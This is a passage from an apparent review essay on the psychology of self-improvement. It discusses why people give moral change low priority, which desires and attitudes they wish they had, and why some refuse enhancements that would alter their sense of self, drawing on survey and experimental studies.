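Gander and Wagner found that people who rated themselves low on a moral strength only sometimes wanted more of it. Among the English speakers, those who rated themselves low on fairness, teamwork or forgiveness were no keener than others to improve. Among the German speakers, who filled in a much longer questionnaire, those who rated themselves low on these strengths did want more of them. When informants rated the German speakers instead, the relationship disappeared for honesty and teamwork but held for kindness and fairness.

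People may mind their moral failings less than their anxiety or laziness, but part of the problem may be that self-reports don't measure honesty well. In Gander and Wagner's data, the median correlation between self-ratings and informants' ratings across the 24 strengths was .37, and honesty had the lowest, at .17. A dishonest person may describe himself as honest because he believes it or because he is lying. If a questionnaire doesn't identify dishonest people, it can't show whether they want to be more honest.

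### Five explanations

Sun and Berman have tested the main explanations for why moral change is a low priority. An early version of their paper, *People Prioritize Well-Being Over Morality in the Context of Self-Improvement*, reported three studies with 252, 303 and 301 participants. The published version, *What's in It for Me?* (2025), adds a supplementary study of 110 people. All participants were in the United Kingdom.

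Participants imagined that they had changed one trait enough to make a noticeable difference in daily life, and predicted the effects. Some predictions were about other traits, such as whether becoming less anxious would also make them more sociable. Sun and Berman could then compare these predictions with the changes people wanted.

| Explanation | Why people would neglect moral change | Did the results fit? |
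| --- | --- | --- |
| Deficits | They see fewer shortcomings in their morals | Yes |
| Identity | Changing a central trait would make them a different person, and moral traits are central | No |
| Enabling other traits | Improving a central trait improves others too, and moral traits are not central | No |
| Personal fulfilment | Moral change would do less for their own lives | Yes |
| Ease of change | Moral traits are harder to change | No |

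The explanations about identity and about enabling other traits make opposite predictions. If people fear losing themselves, they should avoid changing traits that influence many other traits. This would explain the neglect of morality only if people saw moral traits as unusually influential. If people want the most improvement for their effort, they should change influential traits first, which would explain the neglect only if they saw moral traits as unusually uninfluential. *What's In It for Me?* reports that people did not see moral traits as unusual in either direction.

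These results come from comparing what people expect with what they want, so it is uncertain which influences the other. Someone might first want to be more efficient and then come up with reasons why it would improve her life.

### Moral enough already

The deficit explanation is close to the claim that people think they are already moral enough. Berman and Sun concluded that people see themselves as very moral, or even close to optimally moral, and that this is one reason they have other priorities.

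Self-ratings cannot be the whole explanation, because Sun and Goodwin found that people wanted to change their moral traits less than other traits even after accounting for how they rated themselves. On average, someone who gives themselves the same middling score for fairness and productiveness would still be keener to become more productive.

Marta might still think that her middling fairness is good enough. People can admit that they have room to improve morally without feeling any need to, so adjusting for their self-ratings does not rule out this possibility. Berman suggests that people think it very bad to fall below a certain moral level but feel no duty to rise above it. In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* (2019), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that most people look at how their peers behave and aim to be about as good. On that view, someone who pays her taxes and is polite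 to waiters has already reached her target. Productiveness has no such target, since people usually want to get more done however much they already do.

People's high opinion of their own morals may also be mistaken. The Max Planck Institute's *KNOW-THYSELF* project starts from the premise that people commonly see themselves as more moral than their actions indicate, and that this makes them less motivated to improve. *Moral Improvement of Self, Social Relations, and Society*, a 2023 research review by the psychologists Leach and Iyer, gives a similar account. To want to be more moral, people have to accept that they are less moral than they could be, which conflicts with their wish to think well of themselves and to see their behaviour as consistent. Berman says that admitting you are disorganised is easier than admitting you are not as good a person as you should be.

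If this is right, people who get a more accurate picture of themselves should want more moral change. The KNOW-THYSELF team tested this in a large experiment with four groups. One received feedback on their personality, one did guided introspection, one did both, and a control group did neither. Feedback did the most to motivate people to set goals for moral change, according to CORDIS's *Increasing Self-Knowledge to Promote Moral Behavior*, the project's report to the European Union.

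The result is encouraging but hard to interpret. The team's earlier pilot studies had favoured feedback based on people's own answers, and found that reports from peers added little. Feedback based on people's own answers can do little to correct a flattering self-image, because it comes from that same self-image. It may work mainly by making people think about their morals, or by showing their scores side by side so that the lowest one stands out.

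Self-flattery may also vary between cultures. Leach and Iyer cite a review that found that Japanese people tend to be more self-critical than Western psychology assumes, and that this seems to help them make plans to improve. Sun and Berman's participants were in Britain, and Gander and Wagner's were German speakers and mostly Americans, Australians and others who could take a test in English. People elsewhere might be quicker to say they need to become better.

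### What people expect to gain

Sun and Berman's other surviving explanation is that people choose changes they think will improve their own lives. Even after accounting for perceived shortcomings, participants most wanted changes that they expected to help them achieve their goals, such as becoming more intelligent or efficient, or to make them happier, such as becoming more sociable or less anxious. Expected gains in meaning, social connection or status mattered less. Goals and happiness are separate motives. Beautiful Minds reports that people wanted to be more efficient, organised, responsible and self-controlled, although they did not think they lacked these traits or that more of them would make them much happier.

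People expected to be happier if they became more compassionate, honest or moral, but they expected other changes to make them happier still. In Sun and Berman's first study, the definition of morality mentioned self-sacrifice, which might have made moral improvement sound like a burden. They left self-sacrifice out of the definition in their next study, and participants still expected more happiness and success from non-moral changes than from moral ones.

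People wanted different benefits. In the earlier version of the paper, people's expectations about an outcome predicted their wishes more strongly if they valued that outcome. For example, someone who cared about status was more interested in traits she thought would raise hers.

Gander and Wagner reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They gave each of the 24 strengths a score for moral value. To calculate it, they took data from an earlier study in which people had rated their own moral character on a single nine-point question, and checked how closely those ratings went with each strength. They then used a statistical model to predict how much each person wanted to change on each strength. Leaving out the terms for differences between individuals and between strengths that the model did not otherwise explain, it was:

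wish to change = a + b₁ × own level + b₂ × own well-being + b₃ × moral value of the strength

A negative b₃ means that people want less of an increase in moral strengths than in other strengths on which they score the same. The value was −.14 for the German speakers and −.09 for the English speakers. If one strength had a moral value one standard deviation higher than another, the wish to increase it was slightly weaker, by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

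Gander and Wagner then replaced moral value with each strength's link to well-being, meaning how closely having the strength went with being happy and thriving. A closer link predicted a stronger wish to change, with figures of .23 and .11. When they entered moral value, the link to well-being, the typical level of each strength and how much society values it into one model, only the link to well-being was a statistically significant predictor in both groups. Among the English speakers, the best predictor was how much participants themselves thought a strength contributes to well-being.

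The result for moral value can change like this because moral strengths tend to have weaker links to well-being (a rank correlation of about −.3). A model that contains only moral value therefore attributes some of the effect of well-being to moral value. Similarly, shoe size predicts how well children read, but not once the model includes age.

The combined model does not prove that moral value has no effect of its own. With only 24 strengths to compare, it is difficult to separate two overlapping attributes. The effect of moral value was also barely significant to begin with. The confidence interval stopped at −.02 in both groups, so a small change in the estimate or slightly more uncertainty would have made it non-significant. The measure of moral value was rough too, since it depended on what people who consider themselves virtuous say about their other traits. It would be better to ask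 each participant how moral they consider each strength.

Among the 1,818 people who described a moral improvement, the best predictor of their motivation to make it was how much they expected it to improve their own well-being. Expected benefits to other people were a weaker predictor. In the Washington University in St. Louis interview *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*, Sun says that nearly half of the participants in one of the two studies were most motivated to change for their own sake. Another 16% were thinking mainly of their immediate family, and fewer were thinking of friends, acquaintances or people in general.

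Wanting to change "for my own sake" is not always selfish. A woman who wants to stop lying because she cannot respect herself when she lies wants this for her own sake, but she also cares about honesty. The finding about well-being is harder to explain this way, though many people would expect a clear conscience to bring peace of mind, which is part of well-being.

Participants generally expected becoming more honest to bring fewer benefits, both to themselves and to others, than other moral improvements. Sun suggests that they were thinking of white lies, which spare people's feelings. This may help explain why compassion was the more popular goal, since becoming more compassionate is probably less likely to upset friends than telling the truth more often.

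If people put off moral improvement because they expect little from it, they may be wrong. Psyche describes studies that compared people's well-being with their moral character as judged by those who knew them. The participants included American students, Chinese engineers who rated their teammates, and people whom others had nominated as the most moral, least moral or morally average person they knew. Those with better moral reputations generally reported more meaning in life and tended to be happier.

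The studies did not test whether becoming more moral makes a person happier. People may like and trust someone who is kind and honest, which would make her life more pleasant. Or being happier may make people more moral, because people preoccupied with their own distress have less attention for others. One of Gander and Wagner's results fits this second possibility. Among the English speakers, happier people had a slightly stronger wish to become more honest and humble than less happy people who were equally honest and humble. The German speakers showed no such difference.

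## Wanting to have different motives, tastes and attitudes

Researchers who survey people about the traits they want rarely ask which desires they want to have, so most of the evidence on these second-order desires comes from research on other topics, such as temptation, social media, persuasion and therapy.

An answer in these studies can mean several things. A smoker who complains about cigarettes, for example, may want to stop smoking, want to stop craving cigarettes, or regret that she ever started. One way to tell the first two apart is to ask what would satisfy her. Locking her cigarettes away would be enough if she only wants to stop smoking, but not if she wants to be rid of the craving. She could also regret having started without wanting either change now, perhaps because she is seventy and thinks it is too late to bother.

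| Research on | What people report | What the answer comes closest to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday temptation | whether a desire conflicts with their goals | a wish to act differently |
| Phone use | how much less they would ideally use their phones | a wish to act differently |
| Social media on campus | whether they would pay to switch off everyone's accounts | regret that the product exists |
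| Desired attitudes | how much they would like to like something | a wish to want differently |
| Empathy | whether they want more concern for others | a wish for a trait and for the motives that come with it |
| Courses on values | how important goals such as wealth are to them | none of these, since nobody asks what they wish |

### Everyday desires

People often have desires that conflict with their goals. For *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) gave 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, a BlackBerry to carry for a week. The participants were 25 years old on average, and most were students. Each time the device signalled, at seven random moments a day, they reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour, how strong it was and how much it conflicted with their goals. They also said whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted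 on it.

Participants reported 7,827 desires, most often for food, sleep and drink. About 47% conflicted with a goal at least mildly, and about 20% conflicted quite a lot or highly. Participants tried to resist 42% of their desires. They acted on 17% of the desires they tried to resist and 70% of those they did not.

The 47% is not the share of desires that people would rather not have, because the researchers did not ask participants whether they wished a desire away. In *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) sorted the same reports by type and found that desires for sleep and leisure conflicted most with other goals. A student who fights off sleep to finish an essay wants to stay awake tonight, but she probably doesn't wish that she never felt tired. She has two first-order desires and cannot satisfy both. Some of the reported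 conflicts may have involved second-order desires and others not.

People mostly named practical goals. Of 7,573 conflicting goals, 29% concerned the use of time, 28% achievement and 23% health. Participants named moral integrity only 117 times (1.5%) and sexual fidelity 64 times. This fits the low priority people give to moral improvement, although they may have had moral reasons for some of the other goals, such as wanting to use their time well because their family depends on them.

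How much conflict people feel also depends on their standards. Hofmann and colleagues had 69 other people rate how problematic each type of desire would be for an average person. Women reported slightly more conflict than men, although the raters judged women's desires less problematic. Perfectionists also reported more conflict. Participants who felt entitled to special treatment reported less, even though the raters judged their desires, if anything, a little more problematic. A person can therefore have few unwelcome desires either because she wants sensible things or because she seldom objects to what she wants.

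In the Würzburg study, people with good self-control had somewhat weaker desires, felt less conflict and resisted temptation less often. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel et al., 2026) likewise describes people with high self-control as having fewer conflicts between desires and goals, and not necessarily as better at resisting.

That makes the popular wish for more self-control harder to interpret. Gander and Wagner's trainees chose to work on self-regulation more often than any other strength. Some may have pictured themselves resisting a cake they wanted. If they became like people who score high on self-control, they might want the cake less, or arrange their lives so that they seldom came across one. Only wanting the cake less would be a change in their desires.

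### Cigarettes and phones

A desire can evidently be unwelcome without being strong. The desire to smoke is a standard example of an unwanted desire, and in the Würzburg study, desires for tobacco conflicted with people's goals more than most. Yet desires for tobacco and alcohol were the weakest on average of all the types. Across all desires, strength and conflict were unrelated. Smokers who can light up whenever they like may rarely let a craving build, which would lower the average for tobacco.

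Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, note that nicotine users often say they want to quit in the future but find the temptation too strong in the present. Wanting to quit is literally a wish to act differently, but many smokers presumably also want to lose the craving, if only because quitting would then be easy. A survey that asks only about quitting doesn't show how many want to lose the craving, or whether they would still want to if they could quit without effort.

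Allcott and colleagues studied phone use in *Digital Addiction* (2022). In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and recorded their screen time with an app. More than half felt they used their phones too much. About 40% would ideally have cut their use by more than a fifth, while about 42% wanted no change.

The experiment also tested whether people would act on these answers. Some participants could set daily time limits for particular apps, starting the next day. Once they reached a limit, the phone blocked the app. Although nobody paid them to use the feature, 89% did, and their social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, compared with a control group. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. But Allcott and colleagues had guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and expect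 that simply offering the feature would have had less effect.

A time limit, like Marta's locked cupboard, prevents the behaviour without necessarily changing the desire, so people who pay for one show that they want to act differently.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit formation, meaning that using an app less now leads people to use it less later. Participants may have come to want social media less or found other things to do, but the researchers did not ask them why their use stayed lower.

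To estimate how much use people would avoid if they could, the researchers fitted an economic model to these results. In the model, someone has a self-control problem if she plans to use an app less in future and then uses it more than planned when the time comes. The model compares actual use with the use it predicts for the same people without such problems:

share due to self-control problems = (actual use − predicted use without them) / actual use

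The result was 31%, or 48 minutes a day, but self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The estimate depends on the model, and the participants had chosen to join a study of phone use. The estimate rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population. Short videos have also become much more common since 2020. People were partly unaware of their self-control problems, according to the 2022 paper, which complicates any survey. Someone who expects to put her phone down after five minutes has little reason to tell a researcher that she wishes she wanted it less.

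### Wishing a product did not exist

People can also use something every day and wish it did not exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their own accounts for four weeks. They then asked how much students would need, or would pay, if all the other participants at their university deactivated too. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told them their answers could determine whether they received a real offer.

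| Four-week value to current users | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment needed to deactivate alone | $55 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to deactivate, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would rather everyone deactivated | 60% | 46% |

The first row may not mean that the apps make students better off. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual measure takes everyone else's use as given. A student may value Instagram mainly because being the only one without it would be worse. When the researchers asked users who wished an app didn't exist why they still used it, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% of the Instagram users and 40% of the TikTok users.

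These students may want different circumstances rather than different desires. Someone who checks Instagram because her friends arrange everything there may think her wish to check it is sensible. If the app vanished, she would lose that wish too, but only as a side effect. However, Bursztyn and colleagues list addiction among the other reasons for using the apps, so some participants may have wanted to be rid of both the app and the desire.

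The wording of the question also mattered here. When the researchers asked users directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 57% of Instagram users said yes, but only 33% of TikTok users did. TikTok had ranked higher in the answers about money. A world without TikTok is a bigger change than four quiet weeks on campus, so people could answer the two questions differently without contradicting themselves. It would still be unwise to treat either figure as the share of users who regret that an app exists. The comparison with Maps is more convincing. Only 5% of participants wanted a world without it, so they weren't objecting to apps in general.

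### Attitudes people wish they had

Research on desired attitudes comes closest to measuring second-order desires in the laboratory. An attitude here is an evaluation of something as good or bad, and a desired attitude is the evaluation someone wishes they had. A shopper who likes Walmart for its prices may wish he disliked it because of how it treats workers, and a dieter may wish she enjoyed kale.

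The psychologist Kenneth DeMarree and colleagues developed the idea. Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues (2023), in *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change*, describe how researchers measure desired attitudes. Participants first rate how much they like something. The researcher explains that people's attitudes sometimes differ from the ones they want or feel they should have. Participants then use the same kind of scale to rate their ideal attitude and the attitude they ought to have. The researcher averages these two ratings and compares the result with the actual attitude. Alternatively, participants say directly how much more or less they want to like it.

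People seem to act on these wishes. In one of DeMarree's studies, people who wished they liked coffee more added more sweetener and creamer to it, while those who already liked it added less. People also look for information that fits the attitude they want. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people who wish they liked Hillary Clinton more are likely to seek out favourable information about her, even if they don't much like her now.

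Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues tested whether people can bring themselves to hold an attitude they want without new information. In two of their samples, 119 Canadian students and 514 American volunteers rated an abstract painting, then read a made-up story that the painter had either resisted the Nazis or sympathised with them. They rated the painting again, rated the attitudes they wanted to have, thought about their earlier reactions and gave a final rating.

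Many people's opinions changed less than they wanted. Among those who read that the painter was a Nazi sympathiser, 79% of the students and 66% of the volunteers wanted a more negative opinion of the painting than they had. They already liked it less than before, but apparently still found the colours pleasant. Researchers can therefore easily create a gap between actual and desired attitudes, but these percentages don't measure how common such gaps are in ordinary life.

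To test whether the gap predicted later change, the researchers used a statistical model:

final attitude = a + b₁ × first attitude + b₂ × second attitude + b₃ × desired attitude

A positive b₃ means that, among people who had given the painting the same ratings so far, those who wanted to like it more ended up liking it more. A desired attitude one point higher went with a final rating .31 points higher for the students and .19 points higher for the volunteers. In another experiment with 201 students, the link held even when the researchers did not prompt participants to think over their earlier reactions.

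The evidence was weaker when the subject was a politician whose views matched or clashed with the participant's own. b₃ was .15 in a sample of 324 students and .08 in a sample of 700. In the larger sample, 251 people failed an attention check, mostly by leaving it blank. The result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded all of them, but it was significant when they excluded only those who had given a wrong answer.

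The apparent changes took place within a few minutes, and some may not have been real. The second rating came from a single question and the final one from eight. If the single question measured people's opinions imperfectly, their desired attitudes may have reflected some of what it missed, and would then predict the final rating even if nobody had persuaded themselves of anything. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may still have been reacting to the news about the painter, although they think it telling that desired attitudes predicted the reaction.

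It is also unclear whether the measure captures what people want to feel or what they think they should feel. Higgins distinguished the person one would like to be (ideal) from the person one has a duty to be (ought). In the painting experiments, ideal and ought ratings correlated closely (.75 to .82), and the researchers mostly treated them as one. Perhaps people want to feel what they think they should feel about a Nazi's painting. The two might differ more for attitudes toward kale or a difficult colleague.

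Liking something is also not quite the same as wanting it. A woman who wishes she liked a painting may not want to own it or look at it again. The measure therefore works best for tastes that lead to action, such as tastes in food. It is less informative about motives such as ambition, envy or the wish for revenge, which people can have without rating anything as good or bad.

### Changes in moral outlook and values

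Wanting more empathy is partly a wish about motives, because a person who feels more concern for others will usually want to help them more. *Moral Migration*, a study by Hannikainen and colleagues, found a widespread wish for more concern for others. To see what happened to people who had this wish, the researchers recorded which changes participants wanted, then measured their empathy and moral outlook every week for 15 weeks.

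Participants especially wanted to get better at seeing things from other people's points of view. *Moral Migration* reports that those who wanted to improve at this, or to have more concern for others, tended to change in that way faster than those who did not. They also moved towards what the researchers call an individualizing morality, which gives most weight to protecting people from harm and treating them fairly, and less to loyalty, authority and purity. This morality is more typical of liberals than of conservatives.

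The researchers think the growth in empathy caused the moral shift. But they did not assign anyone to want more empathy, so something else may have caused both, such as new friends or a course on social justice. If the researchers are right, people who set out to change one thing about themselves also changed another. A conservative student might want to understand her roommate better without wanting to care less about loyalty. Asking her only about empathy would not show whether she wanted both changes.

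A Canadian trial published in 2025 tested whether a course can change what people consider important. Psychologists randomly assigned 137 university students to Korsa, a five-session group course, or to a waiting list. The course uses acceptance and commitment therapy, which encourages people to accept painful thoughts and feelings while acting on what matters to them. In one exercise, students imagine what friends and relatives would say about them on their eightieth birthday.

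Before and after the course, students rated the importance of 30 life goals from 1 to 7. Half were extrinsic, such as wealth, fame and good looks, and half were intrinsic, such as close relationships, personal growth and helping others. The teachers did not tell students which goals were better.

The average importance of extrinsic goals fell from 3.12 to 3.01 among students offered the course and rose from 3.18 to 3.25 among those on the waiting list. The difference was small but statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for students' earlier answers. The importance of intrinsic goals did not change significantly, perhaps because students offered the course already rated them 6.19 out of 7 on average. These students also reported more fulfilling lives afterwards than those on the waiting list.

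Several problems make this result less certain. Of the students offered the course, about a third attended one session or none, and 35% did not complete the second questionnaire, compared with 11% of those on the waiting list. Students who attended more sessions did not change more, which is odd if the sessions caused the change. Students may also have learned that caring about fame sounds shallow, and answered accordingly.

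Even a larger and tidier trial of this kind would not measure the students' second-order desires, because nobody asked them beforehand whether they wished they cared less about money. Some may have long wanted the change, while others may have changed without ever wishing to. To tell the two groups apart, researchers would have to ask people how important each goal is to them and how important they would like it to be, as researchers already do for traits.

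### Liu's account and the workaholic

Liu's distinction between reflexive first-order preferences and reflective second-order ones may explain why people want different motives. Reflection takes more account of long-term goals and the interests of others, so the two kinds of preference can conflict. For example, a man may reflexively prefer to spend his whole pay packet but, after thinking about his future, wish that he preferred to save.

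Workaholism is a good test case because the desire to work is not a bodily urge. Liu describes a workaholic who respects hard work and now opens his laptop on Sunday mornings without deciding to. When he stops to think about it, he wishes he wanted Sundays off.

The Würzburg study fits this description fairly well. Participants tried to resist most other desires more often than the desire to work, but when they did try to resist working, they were especially likely to fail. Only desires for media, such as checking email or social networks, were comparably hard to resist. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that work is hard to resist because it shapes people's identities and daily routines, and because people are penalized for neglecting it. The penalties complicate Liu's account, since someone who works on Sunday because her boss will be angry on Monday may have thought about it very carefully.

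Other workaholics fit the account less well. Suppose a lawyer longs to go home every evening but persuades herself to stay by reasoning about her career. Her reflex is to rest, but on reflection she prefers to work. She may still wish she cared less about her career, and this second-order desire would go against her reflective preference.

A second-order desire can also arise without reflection. The lawyer may pass a neighbour playing football with his children, suddenly wish he cared less about work, and forget the wish by the next corner. Frankfurt's definition covers this case, but Liu's depends on how a preference arises. Preferences are often both reflective and second-order, as with the man who opens his laptop on Sundays, but a researcher who has shown that a preference is reflective still has to establish whether it is second-order.

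### The missing question

No large survey seems to have asked people directly which motives they wish they had. There are also no good figures on particular motives, such as how many people wish they cared less about money, were less ambitious, or no longer wanted revenge on a former spouse.

Researchers could survey this directly by listing such motives and asking people how strongly each one moves them now and how strongly they would like it to. To separate wanting a different motive from wanting to act differently, they could also ask whether people would still want the motive to change if their behaviour stayed the same. The shop assistant who wants to be sociable to sell more would say no.

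People's choices alone don't show which preferences they want to have. Ji points out that economists have used statistical models, or the sets of options people pick, to infer their preferences about choosing, and that the outcomes people want strongly affect which sets they pick. If Marta pays for an app that locks her phone at night, she may want to be free of the urge to scroll, or she may only want to sleep. In *Through the looking glass of choice*, a dissertation at the University of California San Diego, Liu describes how choices can hide conflicts between the preferences people have and those they want. For example, a smoker who wishes he didn't like cigarettes may buy the same packet as one who is happy to like them.

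The dissertation also presents initial evidence for a way of measuring these conflicts, but another of its findings suggests that honest answers may be hard to get. People exaggerated their self-control when they thought a possible future partner in a cooperative task was watching. They might also be reluctant to admit unwanted desires in front of someone whose trust they need.

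## What people would refuse to change, and what they count as their true self

A woman who turns down the chance to become kinder may think she is kind enough already, or she may feel that the change would make her someone else. Surveys about wishes rarely distinguish having no use for a change from refusing it. Psychologists have learned more about refusal by asking people whether they would take imaginary drugs and whether they would still be themselves after a change.

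### Pills for memory and pills for kindness

*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies on whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their own social, emotional and mental abilities. The participants were 357 American university students who answered online, according to a review, *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014).

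Students rated how fundamental each of 19 traits was to a person's identity and said whether they would enhance it. In the ranking given in Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), reflexes were rated least fundamental, followed by rote memory, wakefulness and the ability to learn foreign languages. Concentration, self-control and creativity were in the middle. Motivation, mood, self-confidence and empathy were near the top, and kindness was rated most fundamental.

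Students were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental. Carter (2015) reports in *Putting a Price on Empathy* that the lowest figures were for enhancing empathy (13%) and kindness (9%). The concern students mentioned most often was authenticity.

The students used a different standard when deciding what other people should be allowed to take. When they considered bans, they thought about fairness and competition. Their views on whether an enhancement was morally acceptable strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves. For example, a student could find a kindness pill morally acceptable but not want to take it.

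Riis and colleagues then varied the advertising. Some taglines presented a drug as enhancing the person's fundamental self, and others as enabling it. The fundamental trait in this study was social comfort, or how comfortable someone feels when meeting new people. The enabling taglines made students more interested in the drug and removed their preference for enhancing less fundamental traits. Advertisers had already used this approach for the antidepressant Paxil, with the tagline "Paxil gets you back to being you". Carter doubts that enabling taglines would work as well for kindness or empathy, because students considered social comfort less fundamental than either and were already far more willing to enhance it.

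Surprisingly, self-confidence ranked just below empathy among the traits students were reluctant to enhance, even though most of Ackerman's students who wanted to change gave becoming more confident as a reason. The pill probably explains much of the difference. Schelle and colleagues describe research in which people objected more to artificial substances than to natural ones, and more to injections than to pills. Someone may want to become more confident by speaking up in meetings but feel that confidence from a pill would not be her own. The study by Riis and colleagues is therefore better evidence of which changes people would refuse from a drug than of which they would refuse altogether.

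### Later tests

The closest later test gave a mixed result. In *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*, Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018) presented 894 online workers with the eight most fundamental and eight least fundamental traits from the earlier research. Participants imagined a brain stimulator called Ceremode, in limited supply, that could improve one ability at a time without side effects. Half rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to use it on themselves, and the other half rated how likely they would be to use it on other people. Before analysing the data, the researchers publicly registered their prediction that people would be less willing to change the more fundamental traits.

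On average, people were no less willing to change core traits than peripheral ones, but this average combines two opposite tendencies. The researchers' statistical model implies that people were about 0.17 points less willing to change core traits than peripheral ones in themselves, but about 0.18 points more willing to change core traits than peripheral ones in others. The first figure agrees with the original finding, but the effect is small, and it doesn't reflect attitudes to enhancement alone because half of the questions asked about repairing an ability after a brain injury.

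Medaglia and colleagues suggest that people may want to restore the "true" selves that others have lost through injury. Or people may think they have enough kindness and empathy themselves and would like everyone else to have more.

Other evidence is less direct. Schelle and colleagues found mixed results on authenticity across the 40 publications they reviewed. *Human Enhancement Technologies* (Immordino, Macis and colleagues, 2026) described such technologies to a nationally representative sample of 5,556 Americans, varying the benefit, purpose and risk at random. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The demand for human enhancement technologies* (2026), about 28% would not adopt one however large the benefit. They objected to the idea of enhancement itself, and the risks had little to do with their refusal. Most of them did not want to forbid others from using the technologies,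 which fits the gap Riis and colleagues found between what students would take and what they would allow.

This is perhaps the best estimate of how many people refuse enhancement outright, rather than just thinking it isn't worth the trouble. It doesn't show whether they would refuse the same improvement if they could get it through practice.

### Too precious to change, or already good enough

In Overcoming Bias' *Improved Cores Unwanted*, the economist Robin Hanson concludes from the work of Riis and colleagues that people are less eager to improve a feature the more they see it as part of who they are. He suspects the same is true of beliefs, so that someone whose identity depends on a belief would be slow to improve it through evidence or analysis. This extension is a conjecture, since the studies covered only traits and abilities.

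Several readers of Overcoming Bias offered simpler explanations. People who try to be kind may assume that they already are, and blame their failures on misunderstandings. Asking to be made kinder also means admitting a lack of kindness. One reader first imagined a pill that made people kinder even when they were already kind enough, and found the idea appealing only if the pill gave people a better sense of when kindness is appropriate.

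The first of these explanations is plausible, since people tend to rate their own morals highly. Carter also expects few people to volunteer for moral enhancement, partly because most would not think they needed it. But one reader who reported being well below average in kindness and empathy did not want more of either, so a high opinion of oneself does not explain every refusal.

The advertising study is also hard to explain by contentment alone. If students had already had all the social comfort they wanted, calling the drug "enabling" should not have made them want more. But the study does not show which explanation is right for kindness, where contentment seems most likely. To find out, researchers could ask people how kind they are and how kind they would like to be, then offer those who want to be kinder the same improvement under both descriptions.

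Ackerman asked students why they did not want to change their personalities, and they mostly said they were content with themselves. Ackerman had expected this and distinguished two kinds of contentment. Some people think their traits are already at a good level. Others see their flaws but are happy with themselves anyway, like someone who thinks it would be nice to be more agreeable but not worth the effort. Ackerman also predicted that some students would find change too difficult, think it impossible, or fear upsetting other parts of a life that was going well. Ackerman did not include fear of becoming a different person among the predicted reasons.

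Students who did not want to change also tended to have more unconditional positive self-regard, which means liking oneself regardless of how things are going. But they expected change to be harder and had less hope of succeeding. This makes their contentment harder to interpret, because a student who has repeatedly failed to become tidier, for example, may tell herself and the researcher that she is happy as she is.

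Contentment is also a weaker obstacle to change than refusal. A man who likes himself as he is might still accept more patience if it required no effort or sacrifice, but he might not if he thought it would make him a different person.

### Becoming better and staying oneself

In *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, Molouki and Bartels (2017) asked people more directly whether they would still be themselves if their characteristics changed. In the first of five online studies, 292 people imagined that each of 40 of their own characteristics would change, improve or worsen. They then answered on a slider from 0 ("I will really be myself") to 100 ("I will not at all be ...").

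People rated changes for the better as less disruptive (27 on average) than changes for the worse (50). When the question didn't give a direction, the average was 44, close to the rating for decline, perhaps because people already expected to improve and took "change" to mean something unwelcome. For the same reason, a survey that asks people whether they want their personality to "change" may put some of them off.

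The type of characteristic also mattered. The first column below comes from people who imagined a change with no specified direction. The second comes from another study, in which 310 people chose the five characteristics they most wanted to improve and the five they most wanted to keep the same.

| Type of characteristic | Disruption if it changed (0 to 100) | Share of choices in which people wanted to keep it the same |
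| --- | --- | --- |
| Morality | 63 | 79% |
| Personality | 48 | 53% |
| Preferences | 37 | 32% |
| Experiences | 31 | 29% |
| Memories | 26 | 51% |

The 79% means that when people picked a moral characteristic, they put it on the list of things to keep about four times in five. It is not the share of people who would refuse to become more moral, and people may have kept these characteristics because they thought them good enough. When people picked a preference, they wanted to improve it about two-thirds of the time. People seem less attached to their preferences than to their morals, which suggests that many would not mind having some different desires.

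People found a decline less disruptive to imagine if they already expected it. In the second study, 299 people picked characteristics that they expected to improve, worsen or stay the same. Imagining a characteristic getting worse produced an average disruption rating of 72 if they expected it to stay the same, but only 40 if they already expected it to get worse. Someone who has long expected her memory to fade can imagine losing it and still being the same person.

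People's desires also affected how much they felt like themselves. Among the 310 people in the third study, staying the same was rated 14 for a characteristic they wanted to keep and 33 for one they wanted to improve. Failing to change could therefore make people feel less like themselves. Molouki and Bartels conclude that people define themselves partly by who they expect and want to become.

Two less interesting explanations could account for these results. People may want to keep characteristics that are already close to perfect, which leaves plenty of room for decline but little for improvement. Or they may have been comparing each change with their ideal selves and ignoring the question about being themselves. The last two studies, with 399 and 361 people, addressed both. The effect of expectations remained after the researchers adjusted for how good people thought each characteristic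 already was. People also answered differently when asked explicitly about their ideal selves, giving staying the same a rating of 37, compared with 21 for the original question.

The slider may still have partly measured approval. People often say "that isn't really me" about behaviour they are ashamed of, even when they do it every week. Participants were also only imagining the changes, and someone who actually becomes much more outgoing may find it stranger than she expected.

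Sun and Berman found no sign that people neglect moral change because they fear losing themselves, which makes sense if improvement barely threatens people's sense of who they are. The students who turned down kindness pills may have objected less to becoming kinder than to doing so in a way that didn't seem their own.

### The good true self

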